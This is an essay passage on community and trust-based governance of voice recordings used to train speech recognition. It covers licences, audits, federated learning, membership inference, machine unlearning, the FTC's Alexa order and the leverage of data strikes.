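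A restricted licence also binds only people who accept it. In *OpenAI's Whisper Is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), Te Hiku's staff pointed out that OpenAI had trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in 2018. OpenAI didn't need to break Te Hiku's licence, because it could find Māori speech elsewhere on the web. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* considers it likely that Whisper's training data came from speakers who hadn't consented. In an interview for *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), the Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, acknowledged that the Collective can't guarantee that everyone will respect a provider's choices, even on its own platform.

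The choice between open release and restriction matters most for recordings that developers can't easily replace. For sentences that volunteers read from a screen, open release probably does more good than harm. The case for restriction is much stronger for an archive of elders' conversations, because these contain family knowledge and nobody can record them again. People may also have agreed to share something before they could have imagined its use in AI. Creative Commons, which created CC0, asks whether the intentions behind such sharing still hold in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). It also published separate *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (2026) with Local Contexts.

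### A public trust for training data

The projects above rely on communities that already exist. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) instead propose a national public data trust that would control the data for training large AI models on behalf of everyone in the country. Unlike the data trusts of Delacroix and Lawrence, it would act even for people who hadn't joined.

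The trust would hold two main kinds of data. One is the text, images and other material that developers now copy from the web, which the trust would collect and document itself. The other is the ratings and example answers that paid workers produce to improve a model's behaviour. The trust would also seek the private data that users have given companies such as Google and Meta, either by inviting users to transfer it or through a law requiring the companies to hand it over. The authors expect few users to accept the invitation, because most don't think much about data governance.

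A commercial developer that wanted the data would have to accept the trust's terms, which might include outside audits and limits on how people could use the model. It would also pay a share of its revenue into a fund for people, such as artists, whose work helped train the model. For example, a 5% royalty on the $1 billion a year that Apple reportedly pays for Gemini would raise $50 million a year.

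The proposal works only if developers need the trust. Chan and colleagues argue that training the most capable models would be very difficult without data from the web, but think a ban on copying it would be infeasible. A developer could therefore refuse the trust's terms and collect the same pages itself. To discourage this, they propose incentives, possible regulation and technical checks on what data a developer used, but they concede that some of those checks have not yet been shown to be reliable. They also warn that the trust would lose influence as models become able to generate good training data, so they recommend creating it early.

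The paper doesn't discuss voice recordings, and the proposal would work differently for them. Nobody can copy private Alexa requests from the web, so the trust could offer other developers recordings they couldn't get elsewhere, which could help Amazon's competitors considerably. But the trust would have little influence over Amazon, which would keep its originals unless the law made it delete them. The trust would also store people's conversations at home in one more place.

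### Who speaks for a community

Te Hiku has an unusually good answer to this question. The five tribes that own it have trustees, and in 2013 elders and other native speakers met to agree on its direction before it moved into digital technology. But many Māori belong to other tribes, and New Zealand had 21 tribal radio stations in 2021, so a licence from Te Hiku can't settle what all Māori want.

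Most groups for whom speech recognition works badly have no such institution. Black Americans and people with aphasia have many organisations, but none that could sign a licence for the whole group. There is also no membership list of people who share an accent. Viljoen recognises that a democratic system must first identify the relevant public, but her article doesn't provide a procedure for this.

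On the Mozilla Data Collective, whoever uploads the data sets the terms. The uploader may be a group of elders sharing folktales, or a business such as Pangeanic, a commercial supplier of language data that was among the first to offer paid datasets there. SiliconANGLE reports that the Collective reviews every organisation and dataset, but in its terms of service the Collective says only that it may carry out limited checks. This can fairly be called community control when the uploader answers to the speakers, but otherwise it is closer to the contractual intermediaries in the previous section.

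A community body has a reasonable claim to control recordings that people have placed in its care, but a much weaker claim to control all speech in a language. For widely scattered groups, a legislature could instead set minimum standards, such as requiring companies to publish error rates by accent, without choosing anyone to represent the speakers.

### Members who disagree

Viljoen discusses a resident, Cate, who objects when a public authority records her water use. Opting out wouldn't protect her, because the authority could estimate her habits from similar households nearby. If enough people opted out, the authority might plan badly for a drought, and the poorest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that Cate's objection should count in deciding the policy for everyone, but that she shouldn't necessarily have a right to opt out.

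This reasoning justifies less compulsion for voice data than for water data. An authority that shares out scarce water may need data on nearly every home, but speech recognition needs only a varied sample of speakers. Te Hiku gathered hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers in ten days. There is little reason, then, to force Cate to contribute her voice, and a community could set the terms for a shared collection while letting any member decline to take part.

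A member who wants to share data that the community would withhold is harder to accommodate. Te Hiku's licence wouldn't stop a Māori speaker from giving her own recordings to Google, because it covers only what Te Hiku holds. A community that could forbid this would have more influence over companies, but it would be deciding what she may do with her own voice. That power seems excessive for ordinary speech, though there is a stronger case for applying it to ceremonies or family histories that she didn't create alone.

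Cate is right that an opt-out can't protect her if an agency uses dialect recognition against people like her, whether or not her voice helped to train it. Only a rule about how the software is used would protect her, such as a ban on using it to decide asylum claims. Public control is more valuable for setting such rules than for deciding who must contribute recordings.

### Access by the state

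A government that controls voice data may want to listen to it. Chan and colleagues imagine a government pressuring the trust to supply data for a model for its intelligence services. They would make the trust independent in the way central banks are, and let it keep some of the royalties so that it didn't rely on government money.

Viljoen points to statistical agencies and libraries as public bodies that already protect sensitive information. Their record is mostly good, but a legislature can remove the protections it creates. During the Second World War, the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

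Communities that have been harmed by a state have particular reason to prefer their own institutions. Viljoen cites a Mozilla survey of organisations developing new ways to govern data, in which almost all respondents thought people would trust a collective of their peers more than the government. But independent institutions still need money. Te Hiku built its speech tools partly with grants from New Zealand's government, and a future government could stop paying them.

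Police can already demand recordings from Amazon with a warrant, so company control doesn't prevent police access. But one national collection would be easier to search than the records of several companies. The risk depends heavily on what the collection contains. Requests recorded in people's kitchens could reveal who was at home and what they said, but sentences that volunteers read from a screen are of little use to the police. A public body could reduce the risk by accepting only speech that people had deliberately donated and storing it without their names.

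## Can an intermediary enforce limits on training?

An Irish data trust and a Māori radio station would both have to rely on developers to keep to the terms they accept. A developer that promised to use members' recordings only for speech recognition could also use them to train a synthetic voice, in a data centre the trustees never visit. The finished model wouldn't come with a list of the recordings used to train it. Trustees have several ways to prevent or detect such misuse, and most work much better before the developer has a copy of the recordings.

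### Licence terms and audits

Besides naming the permitted uses, a licence can require the developer to keep records of each training run and let an auditor inspect them. It can also set a payment for each breach, so the intermediary doesn't have to prove what a misused recording was worth.

The auditor could compute a hash of each licensed file, a short code that identifies its exact contents, and search for those hashes in the developer's lists of training files. A match in the list for a speech synthesis model would be strong evidence of a breach, but a search with no matches would be much weaker evidence of compliance. Trimming a tenth of a second of silence from a file changes its hash, and the developer might have trained on the transcripts instead, or on artificial speech from a model that had learned from the recordings. The auditor also depends on the developer to disclose every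 system it trains, so audits catch careless developers more reliably than dishonest ones.

An intermediary can make unauthorized sharing easier to trace by adding a few recordings of invented sentences, different for each licensee. If one of those sentences turned up at another company, the intermediary would know which licensee had passed the collection on. Mapmakers have caught copyists the same way, by drawing streets that don't exist.

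Some of the risk arises before there is a contract to enforce. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that a buyer can't judge the quality of data without examining it, and examining it gives the buyer a chance to copy it. An intermediary can reduce this risk by showing developers only a small sample. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that inspection can't establish whether consent was valid, so even an honest developer may not know whether it is allowed to use a recording. Most data deals are private, so it is hard to tell how often sellers obtain or use audit rights.

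### Records of where data went

Better records would make audits easier. Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, modified the open-source voice assistant Mycroft to log each request, the add-on that handled it, the personal data sent and the outside service that received it. Users could then ask which services had their data, and the assistant answered from the log. Because the researchers used existing technology and open standards, they concluded that Amazon and Google could offer something similar and had made a business decision not to.

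Amazon could easily log what it sends to an Alexa skill, but the skill runs on its developer's own computers, where Amazon can't see the code. Huynh and colleagues concede that any further logging would be up to the developer. Their prototype also doesn't cover training. It can show a user that a weather service received her location, but not whether the service later trained a model on it.

An intermediary could ask the developer for a log that covers training. Each recording would carry an identifier and a list of permitted uses, and the training software would reject any file without the right permission and log the identifier of every file it accepted. When a member withdrew, the developer could look up which models had used her recordings. This system would be very useful to a developer that wanted to comply, but one that didn't could train with software that lacked these checks.

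Such records would have to show even more for the public data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed, because the trust would check that developers had trained only on its data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of whole collections can't show whether they included a particular person's recordings.

### Supervised access

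The intermediary can avoid many of these problems by never handing over the recordings. The developer sends its model and training code to the intermediary, whose staff check the code and run it on their own computers. OpenSAFELY, a British research platform, does this with health records. Researchers submit their analysis code and get back results without downloading any patient's record.

Running the training themselves gives trustees much firmer control than a licence does. They can refuse code that trains a synthetic voice, they know exactly which recordings went into which model, and they can leave a departing member's recordings out of the next run without asking anyone.

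Adapting an existing model need not require expensive computing. For an experiment described later in this section, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained three audio models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *AudioTrace*. They used 640 recordings, or about 25 hours of speech based on the recordings' average length, and each run took about 20 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor. A trust could rent that much computing power to help a developer adapt a model to Irish accents, but it couldn't host the training of a large model from scratch.

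Developers have their own reason to refuse, since they would have to trust the intermediary with a model that may be their most valuable secret. Unless the intermediary also runs the finished model for them, the model has to leave the intermediary's systems, along with whatever it learned from the members' data.

### Federated learning

Federated learning would leave the recordings on members' devices, which would send a server only their changes to the model. Recent experiments suggest that this reduces speech recognition accuracy only slightly.

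In *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* (2026), Ali, Falavigna and Brutti simulated federated learning with 100 hours of English audiobooks read by 251 people, treating each reader as a separate device. In each of 100 rounds, 30% of the devices trained the model and the server combined their changes. The federated system got 6.4% of words wrong, against 6.1% for one trained on all the recordings in one place. For Italian, with only 65 readers, the error rates were about 22% and 20.1% respectively. Apple researchers and colleagues had found similar differences in English, French and German. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023), the federated models' error rates were at worst 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset.

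Results could be worse in homes, where smart speakers don't have the accurate transcripts that came with the audiobooks. The larger difficulty for an intermediary is that federated learning keeps recordings on the device but doesn't limit what they are used to train. The developer writes the program that runs on the device. Trustees could demand to approve each version, but Amazon or Apple would have to agree.

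The changes that devices send back can also reveal something about the recordings. Developers can limit this with differential privacy, which caps how far each user can alter the model and adds random noise. Its guarantee compares two sets of users, D and D′, that differ by one person. For any set of possible models R,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ,

where M is the training procedure. The smaller ε and δ are, the less one person's data can affect the outcome. Pelikan and colleagues estimated that a guarantee with ε = 7.2 and δ of one in a billion would add 1.3 percentage points to the error rate if the pool of users were very large. That guarantee is fairly loose, since e^7.2 is about 1,340. A stricter one, with ε = 4.5 and a smaller pool, would add 4.6 points. They considered the method practical only with at least several million users, so a trust with 50,000 members would be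 far too small to use it alone.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine Unlearning* that differential privacy does not also solve the problem of withdrawal. It limits how much any one person's data can change the model, which leaves little to remove, but someone who asks a developer to forget her data is asking for her contribution to be zero. They point out that if every person's contribution were zero, the model would have learned nothing.

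### Testing whether a model learned from a recording

Trustees who suspect a breach could look for evidence in the model. A model is often slightly more confident about recordings it was trained on than about new ones. In membership inference, a tester runs a recording through the model, measures its confidence and treats a score above a threshold as evidence that the recording was used in training. A reliable test would help answer the companies' claim that the Chicago broadcasters hadn't shown any use of their recordings.

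Early work on speech was encouraging. *The Audio Auditor (2019)* proposed a test for whether a voice service had been trained on a person's speech. *SLMIA-SR (2023)* did the same for speaker recognition, and was designed to work with new recordings if the originals weren't available, which would suit a trust whose members had deleted their old recordings. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* that existing tests for whether a speaker's data was used in training already performed well on speech recognition models, while tests for a single recording had more room to improve.

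Results for the newer models that combine audio with a large language model are much less encouraging. A test's score is the chance that it ranks a recording from the training data above one the model never saw, so guessing scores 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a score of 93.8% on a popular set of audiobook recordings. But the published training and test recordings sounded so different that a simple classifier scored 99.8% without using the model at all. On two collections without such differences, the membership tests scored between 49% and 52%.

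Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the training data themselves. They collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026, trained on 640 picked at random, and then tried to identify those 640. Older methods did little better than guessing. Their own method, which prompts the model to write 30 questions about a recording and measures how confidently it answers them, scored between 55% and 60%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unused recordings, it correctly flagged only 6% to 10% of the used ones. Courts should not accept that as proof that a company trained on a particular person's recording.

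The same experiment is more promising for an intermediary. When the testers knew the exact questions and answers used in training, the score rose to about 82%, and they caught more than 40% of the training recordings with the same 5% rate of false accusations. Passing the audio through a codec, which would defeat an auditor's search for matching files, made almost no difference. An individual podcaster doesn't know what text a developer paired with her voice, but an intermediary that supplied transcripts with the recordings would, as long as the developer trained on those transcripts instead of writing its own.

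An intermediary can also test many recordings together. Suppose it tests 1,000 without knowing the training text, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of recordings that weren't used in training. If the developer never used the collection, about 50 would be flagged, give or take 7. If the developer did use it, about 104 would be flagged at the best detection rate in the experiment, a number very unlikely to arise by chance. To set the threshold properly, the trustees would have to hold back a random part of the collection and never release it.

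This calculation assumes that the recordings give independent results, and it depends heavily on the model. The count would be only 57 at the detection rate for Qwen2.5-Omni, another of the three models. Sun and colleagues also trained for three rounds on a small collection, which probably leaves stronger traces of each recording than a brief appearance in a vast one. Even a clear result would show only that the developer had used the collection. That may be enough to prove a breach of licence, but a member still couldn't tell whether her own recordings were included.

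### Making a trained model forget

If a developer has used recordings it shouldn't have, or a member withdraws permission to use hers, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without those recordings. Because retraining can be very expensive, researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that alter the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

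*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a speech recognition model trained on 100 people can be made to forget five of them. The researchers found that one of the model's middle layers held traces of who had been in the training data. Their method pushes a forgotten speaker's recordings away from the cluster they form in that layer, while continuing to train on the other 95 people. The score on a membership test for the five speakers fell from 60.1% to 52.6%, almost the same as the 52.7% for a model retrained without them. The error rate for the remaining speakers stayed below 8%.

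The result is impressive, but the forgetting may have been incomplete. The altered model got 9.55% of the five speakers' words wrong, compared with 11.05% for the model trained without their recordings, so it may still have benefited somewhat from those recordings. The test's success at recognising the 95 people who stayed also rose, from 70.4% to 74.8%. One member's withdrawal could therefore leave the others slightly more exposed.

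A cruder method, which trains the model to get the forgotten speakers' words wrong, produced an error rate of 99.6% on their speech. Some people might want that. *Go Beyond Your Means (2025)* is partly about people who ask that a system be unable to transcribe their voice accurately. But most departing members would presumably still want smart speakers to recognise their speech, so a licence should specify which kind of forgetting it means.

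Removing what someone said from a model is a different task from removing their voice. For *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) at Meta trained an audio model on invented facts about some 800 fictitious people, including phone numbers and salaries. After 40 rounds of training, the model revealed the private answer to 49.4% of spoken questions, even when an unfamiliar synthetic voice asked them. The best unlearning methods reduced leaks by up to 80%, which would still leave that model leaking about one answer in ten. Two of the four methods only trained the model to reply that it couldn't help. That may protect someone's phone number from a casual questioner, but the developer keeps whatever the model learned.

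Unlearning also complicates deletion, because a developer that promptly deletes a departing member's recordings may lose the means to remove their influence from the model. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition (2025)* reports that existing methods usually need both the recordings to be forgotten and the rest of the training data, and proposes a method that needs only the recordings to be forgotten. A careful licence would require the developer to alter the model first and delete the recordings straight afterwards.

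### Fifty members withdraw

Suppose the Irish trust has licensed recordings to a developer, which has trained a speech recognition model on them, and 50 members then withdraw. The trustees notify the developer, which removes their recordings from its training files. The next model won't be trained on those recordings, but the current one still reflects them, and the developer is unlikely to retrain it from scratch for 50 people.

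A developer can prepare for requests to remove data by using sharded training. It divides the data into separate parts, or shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To remove someone's data, the developer retrains only the sub-model that learned from that data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' version, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, the developer also saves each sub-model at several stages and can restart from the last version saved before the person's data was added.

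If the developer spreads members at random across 20 equal shards, each withdrawal has a 95% chance of missing any given shard. The chance that all 50 withdrawals miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The withdrawals therefore affect about 20 × (1 − 0.95^50), or roughly 18, of the shards, and the developer has to repeat nearly all the training. If it had put those 50 people in the same shard, it would have to retrain only one sub-model, or about a twentieth of the full model.

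The numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the developer agrees to train this way. But a developer collecting recordings from scattered individuals has little idea who will leave, and an intermediary could help by supplying its members' recordings as one group and warning the developer that those members are more likely than others to withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed similar grouping for a company whose customers live under different privacy laws. They found that with random placement, sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three withdrawals per shard, so 50 withdrawals from 20 shards would already be close to the limit.

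Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each sub-model learns from less data. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks such as reading house numbers, but by 19.45 points on a harder image recognition task. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about 2 points. These results may not hold for speech. Voting is also hard to use when the sub-models produce sentences, so *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing (2025)* describes a version for speech that averages the sub-models' parameters instead. If grouping members puts most people with a certain accent in one shard, the other 19 sub-models will have few examples of that accent and may outvote the one that handles it well.

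There may be a simpler arrangement for developers that adapt an existing model. They often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The parts that Liu trained made up only 0.14% of the model's parameters. If a developer kept everything it learned from the trust's members in a separate adapter, it could delete that adapter to recover the original model exactly, then train a new one on data from the members who had stayed. This would fail if the developer had merged the adapter into the main model or used its output to train another model, so the licence would have to forbid both.

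### The FTC's Alexa case

A regulator may be able to force a company to cooperate. In May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon over Alexa on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon had told customers they could delete their voice recordings at any time, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio and kept the transcript, which it could still use to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the customer's screen, so it seemed to have been deleted too.

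Amazon also kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The company said it needed the recordings partly to improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that this didn't require keeping them forever. It also alleged that 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it.

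Audits may not catch all the data a company wrongly keeps. According to the complaint, Amazon discovered in February 2018 that it was keeping copies of location data that customers had deleted. It recorded the fault as corrected that October, found the following April that it wasn't, and was still discovering further deletion errors in early 2022. If Amazon's own staff needed four years to find the copies, an outside auditor on a short visit would probably have missed some too.

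Amazon denied breaking the law, as Newsday (2023) reported, but agreed to pay $25 million to settle, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $380 billion. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) has probably mattered more than the payment. It forbids Amazon to use deleted information, once the deletion has been processed, for "the creation or improvement of any Data Product", which explicitly includes models.

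The FTC's order lets Amazon keep using any data product it created before it processed a deletion. If a customer deletes a recording on Tuesday, Amazon can't train a model on it on Wednesday, but it can keep a model it trained on Monday. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote, in a remark quoted by EPIC, that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", and the FTC's press release said the order would stop Amazon from using deleted data to train its algorithms. The press release didn't mention the exception for existing data products.

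A court approved the order that July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon also had to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent objected. But the order doesn't cover recordings that Amazon can't reasonably link to a person, and Amazon's required 20-year privacy programme is for location data, not recordings. Customers still can't check for themselves that a deletion was complete.

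### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has gone further in other cases. On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

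Those companies had allegedly obtained or used the data improperly from the start, whereas customers had willingly spoken to Alexa and the complaint was mainly about the data Amazon kept. This difference doesn't fully explain the milder order, because the FTC also accused Amazon of using unlawfully kept recordings to improve Alexa. Scale probably mattered too, since Amazon had sold more than 100 million Echo devices and destroying the models behind them would have affected many more people than destroying Everalbum's. A large company may therefore be less likely to receive such an order than a small one that did something similar.

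In Europe, much depends on whether a trained model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion, requested by Ireland's regulator, that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the methods someone is reasonably likely to use.

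In the Board's example, a model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice contains personal data because its purpose is to reproduce that voice. Someone who finds a clone of her own voice therefore has a strong case for having it erased. An ordinary speech recognition model is harder to classify. Regulators can count resistance to membership tests as part of the evidence that a model is anonymous, so the weakness of those tests helps the developer. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the developer broke the law in training it.

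The regulators can order developers to delete models they trained unlawfully, but this is little help to the 50 people who left the Irish trust, because their consent was in force when the developer trained its model.

### Limits before and after release

As long as an intermediary holds the only copy of its recordings, it can refuse a developer access, run the training on its own computers, or leave a member out of the next project. None of this depends on the developer's honesty. Once the developer has a copy, the intermediary can still sue over a breach if it can prove one, and a developer with good records can keep a departing member's recordings out of future models. Removing them from a model it has already trained is realistic mainly if the developer split the training data into shards or trained a separate adapter from the start. The intermediary therefore has to negotiate for one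 of these methods before it releases any recordings.

A trust for Alexa users starts at a disadvantage because Amazon already has the users' recordings when the trustees first ask for them. If the trustees objected to further training, they would have no right to inspect Amazon's systems and check that it had stopped. They would know little more than the customers who pressed "delete recording" before mid-2019, who saw the text disappear from the screen but could not check whether Amazon had deleted it.

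## Does withholding voice data change what developers do?

Trustees who can't inspect Amazon's systems could still put pressure on the company if its models needed their members' recordings. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for the power people have because technology depends on data they produce. To use this power, they can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), give it to a competitor (conscious data contribution), or supply misleading data to make a system worse (data poisoning).

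Data poisoning is a poor choice for an intermediary. It may break computer fraud laws, and making a speech recogniser worse would hurt people who can't easily type. If the company detects and deletes the bad data, poisoning has no more effect than a data strike.

### Simulated data strikes

The main estimates of what a data strike can do come from film recommendations, not speech. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) removed the ratings of randomly chosen users from two public collections of film ratings, then retrained the software that predicts which films people will like. They considered 30% of users a realistic size for a strike because surveys had found that about that share of consumers had joined boycotts or similar campaigns. At Netflix, that would have been about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

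In the smaller collection, with about 6,000 users, a strike by 30% of users removed half the benefit of personalised recommendations. In the larger one, which had 20 times as many ratings, it removed 37%. Strikers bore most of the loss in the larger collection, because software with no data on someone's taste can only suggest films that other people rate highly. Users who didn't strike lost 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller collection.

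Speech recognition can work for a first-time user, so Alexa would still work for someone who deleted her whole voice history in a data strike. This makes a strike easier to join but also weaker, because it affects the company mainly through the quality of service for everyone else.

In the simulations, users did far more damage by leaving the service than by withholding their data. With everyone's data, the software picked out 77.4% of the films that users in the smaller collection liked. A data strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, but a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%, mostly because the boycotters no longer received recommendations. A trust that could persuade its members to stop using Alexa would therefore have much more power than one that could only withhold their recordings.

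A strike by similar people can worsen the service more for others like them than for everyone else. When half the women in the smaller collection withdrew their data, recommendations for the remaining women worsened about four times as much as those for men. When users under 18 went on strike, recommendations for the remaining under-18s worsened nine times as much as those for older users. If speech works the same way, a strike by people with one accent would put pressure on the company only if it cared about serving others with that accent.

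### The relation between error and hours of speech

For speech recognition, a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a strike could achieve:

E(D) = E0 + aD^(−b)

D is the number of hours of speech used in training, and E(D) is the resulting model's error rate. E0 is the irreducible error, which more data can't remove, for example because some recordings are unclear or have incorrect transcripts. The rest, aD^(−b), is the reducible error. It equals a after one hour of speech, and b determines how quickly it falls as D increases.

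If people withhold a share s of the hours, the reducible error grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(−b), whatever the values of a and D. The table uses b = 0.3 and an invented model that gets 5% of words wrong, of which 2 percentage points are irreducible.

| Share of hours withheld | Increase in reducible error | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 5.01% |
| 30% | 11% | 5.34% |
| 90% | 100% | 7.99% |

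Few customers would notice the effect of a 30% strike. If Alexa had 100 million users, the Irish trust's 50,000 members would be about 0.05% of them. If their recordings were typical, withholding them would cause about one extra mistake in every 220,000 words.

Even this may overstate the effect, because it assumes that Amazon trains on everything it collects. If 100 million smart speakers each received five three-second requests a day, Amazon would collect more than 400,000 hours of speech daily. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), an Amazon study, used 23,000 hours of requests recorded in homes. With so much to spare, the company could replace the strikers' recordings with other people's without losing any training hours.

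Apple, Google and Microsoft switched to volunteers' audio. This was the closest thing to a real strike, and it suggests the companies could cope with losing most users' recordings.

### Measured values of b

The value 0.3 is close to the 0.299 measured in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) for two kinds of English speech recogniser, trained on up to 11,940 hours of speech. Those systems are now old, and the study counted wrong letters instead of wrong words. The formula also held only when the model was large enough to use the data. The smallest model tested stopped improving after about 170 hours of speech.

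Droppo and Elibol's figure for Alexa requests was much lower, at 0.019, but it isn't comparable because it describes how well a model predicted the next moments of sound rather than how many words it got wrong. *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, a later Amazon study by Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), did measure word errors, for a component that chooses between possible transcripts. Errors again fell predictably with more data, and a model already trained on other text needed less of it.

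Models that learn language directly from sound may depend even less on any one group's recordings. *GSLM2* (2026) reports scaling exponents between 0.04 and 0.06 for three such models, based on tests of language knowledge, not transcription. With an exponent of 0.06, losing 90% of the recorded hours would raise the error by only about 15%. Halving the error would take about 100,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much at 0.3. A developer of such a model would probably look for a better method before bargaining for more recordings.

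### Languages with few recordings

A group that holds most of the recordings in a language is in a much stronger position. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, trained Whisper on different amounts of Kinyarwanda speech. Without this extra training, the model got 44.4% of words wrong. Fifty hours reduced that to 12.5%, 500 hours to 8.2% and the full 1,400 hours to 7.1%.

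Between 50 and 1,400 hours, the total error fell roughly as if b were 0.17 and the irreducible error were zero. A developer that lost 90% of a 500-hour collection would see its error rate rise by about half. If it lost the whole collection, its error rate would return to 44.4%, too high for a useful assistant. A group that controlled all the recordings could therefore demand a lot from the developer, at least for the first 50 hours.

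Nobody controls the supply of Kinyarwanda voice data, because anyone can use Mozilla's large collection. Te Hiku Media restricts its Māori recordings, but OpenAI found Māori speech elsewhere. A company that dislikes the terms for using a small language's data can also leave that language out of its assistant, which hurts the speakers more than the company.

Some languages need more than a small amount of recorded speech. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) covers 13 languages and found that most of the improvement came from the first 50 hours of speech. Meta's MMS model got 72.2% of Bambara words wrong after training on one hour of speech and 19% after 20 hours. But Whisper still got more than 30% of Ewe words wrong after 100 hours.

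Developers can also make up for some missing recordings with larger models. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested speech models of different sizes trained on as many as 150 languages. For the 50 languages with the fewest recordings, increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters lowered the average error rate from 59% to 45%. The amount of speech in each language explained only about half of the variation in error rates.

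### Video, podcasts and public collections

Developers used to depend on people who had agreed to be recorded for research. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data, examined 95 public speech datasets from 1990 to 2024. Early datasets relied mainly on phone calls, audiobooks and volunteers. Since 2018, internet video, especially YouTube, has supplied far more speech data than any other source.

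The audit puts YouTube's contribution at nearly a million hours and the next largest source at under 100,000. These figures are rough, since the paper elsewhere gives a total of 775,000 hours for all the speech datasets. But YouTube is clearly the largest source, so a developer with no assistant users can still obtain an enormous amount of speech.

Withholding recordings from a single company can't remove the speech data that developers have already used for training. OpenAI trained Whisper, an older model, on 680,000 hours of audio without disclosing which recordings it used. Chen and colleagues trained models on up to 360,000 hours of audio, all of it public. OmniVoice, a speech synthesis model released in 2026, was trained on 581,000 hours of open data in many languages.

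An intermediary may have some influence over developers if it holds recordings unlike those they already have. When Chen and colleagues added more speech from the same sources, performance in several languages soon stopped improving. Performance in Korean, Polish and Dutch then improved considerably when the researchers doubled the total amount of speech with recordings from a new source. Requests spoken across a kitchen are unlike most speech on YouTube, so they could be useful even to a developer that already has plenty of recordings.

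Longpre and colleagues also found that dataset licences restricted commercial use for only 26% of the speech hours they audited, while the terms of the original sources restricted it for 78%. It is uncertain whether courts will enforce those terms. If they do, developers will have a stronger reason to pay for recordings that come with clear consent, which an intermediary can offer.

### Machine transcripts and synthetic speech

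Recordings scraped from the web often lack accurate transcripts, but developers can have an existing model transcribe the audio and then train a new model on the result. *VietSuperSpeech* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese conversations, uses this method because paying people to transcribe speech is expensive. The paper warns that the quality of the transcripts depends heavily on how well the existing model understands that kind of speech.

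In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and Morgan (2026) tested the method on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. The models' own confidence scores couldn't separate good transcripts from bad ones. Using a language model to reject implausible sentences helped considerably, but many poor transcripts still got through. Bad transcripts are likely to be hard to filter out for rare accents too, where a developer most needs help and its existing model makes the most mistakes.

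Developers can also generate speech. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues tested this using 54 hours of phone calls between bank customers and staff. A recogniser trained on all the real calls got 8.68% of words wrong. The error rate was 8.45% when synthetic speech replaced 30% of the real speech, and 10.26% when it replaced 90%. Without any training on banking calls, the recogniser got 10.90% of words wrong.

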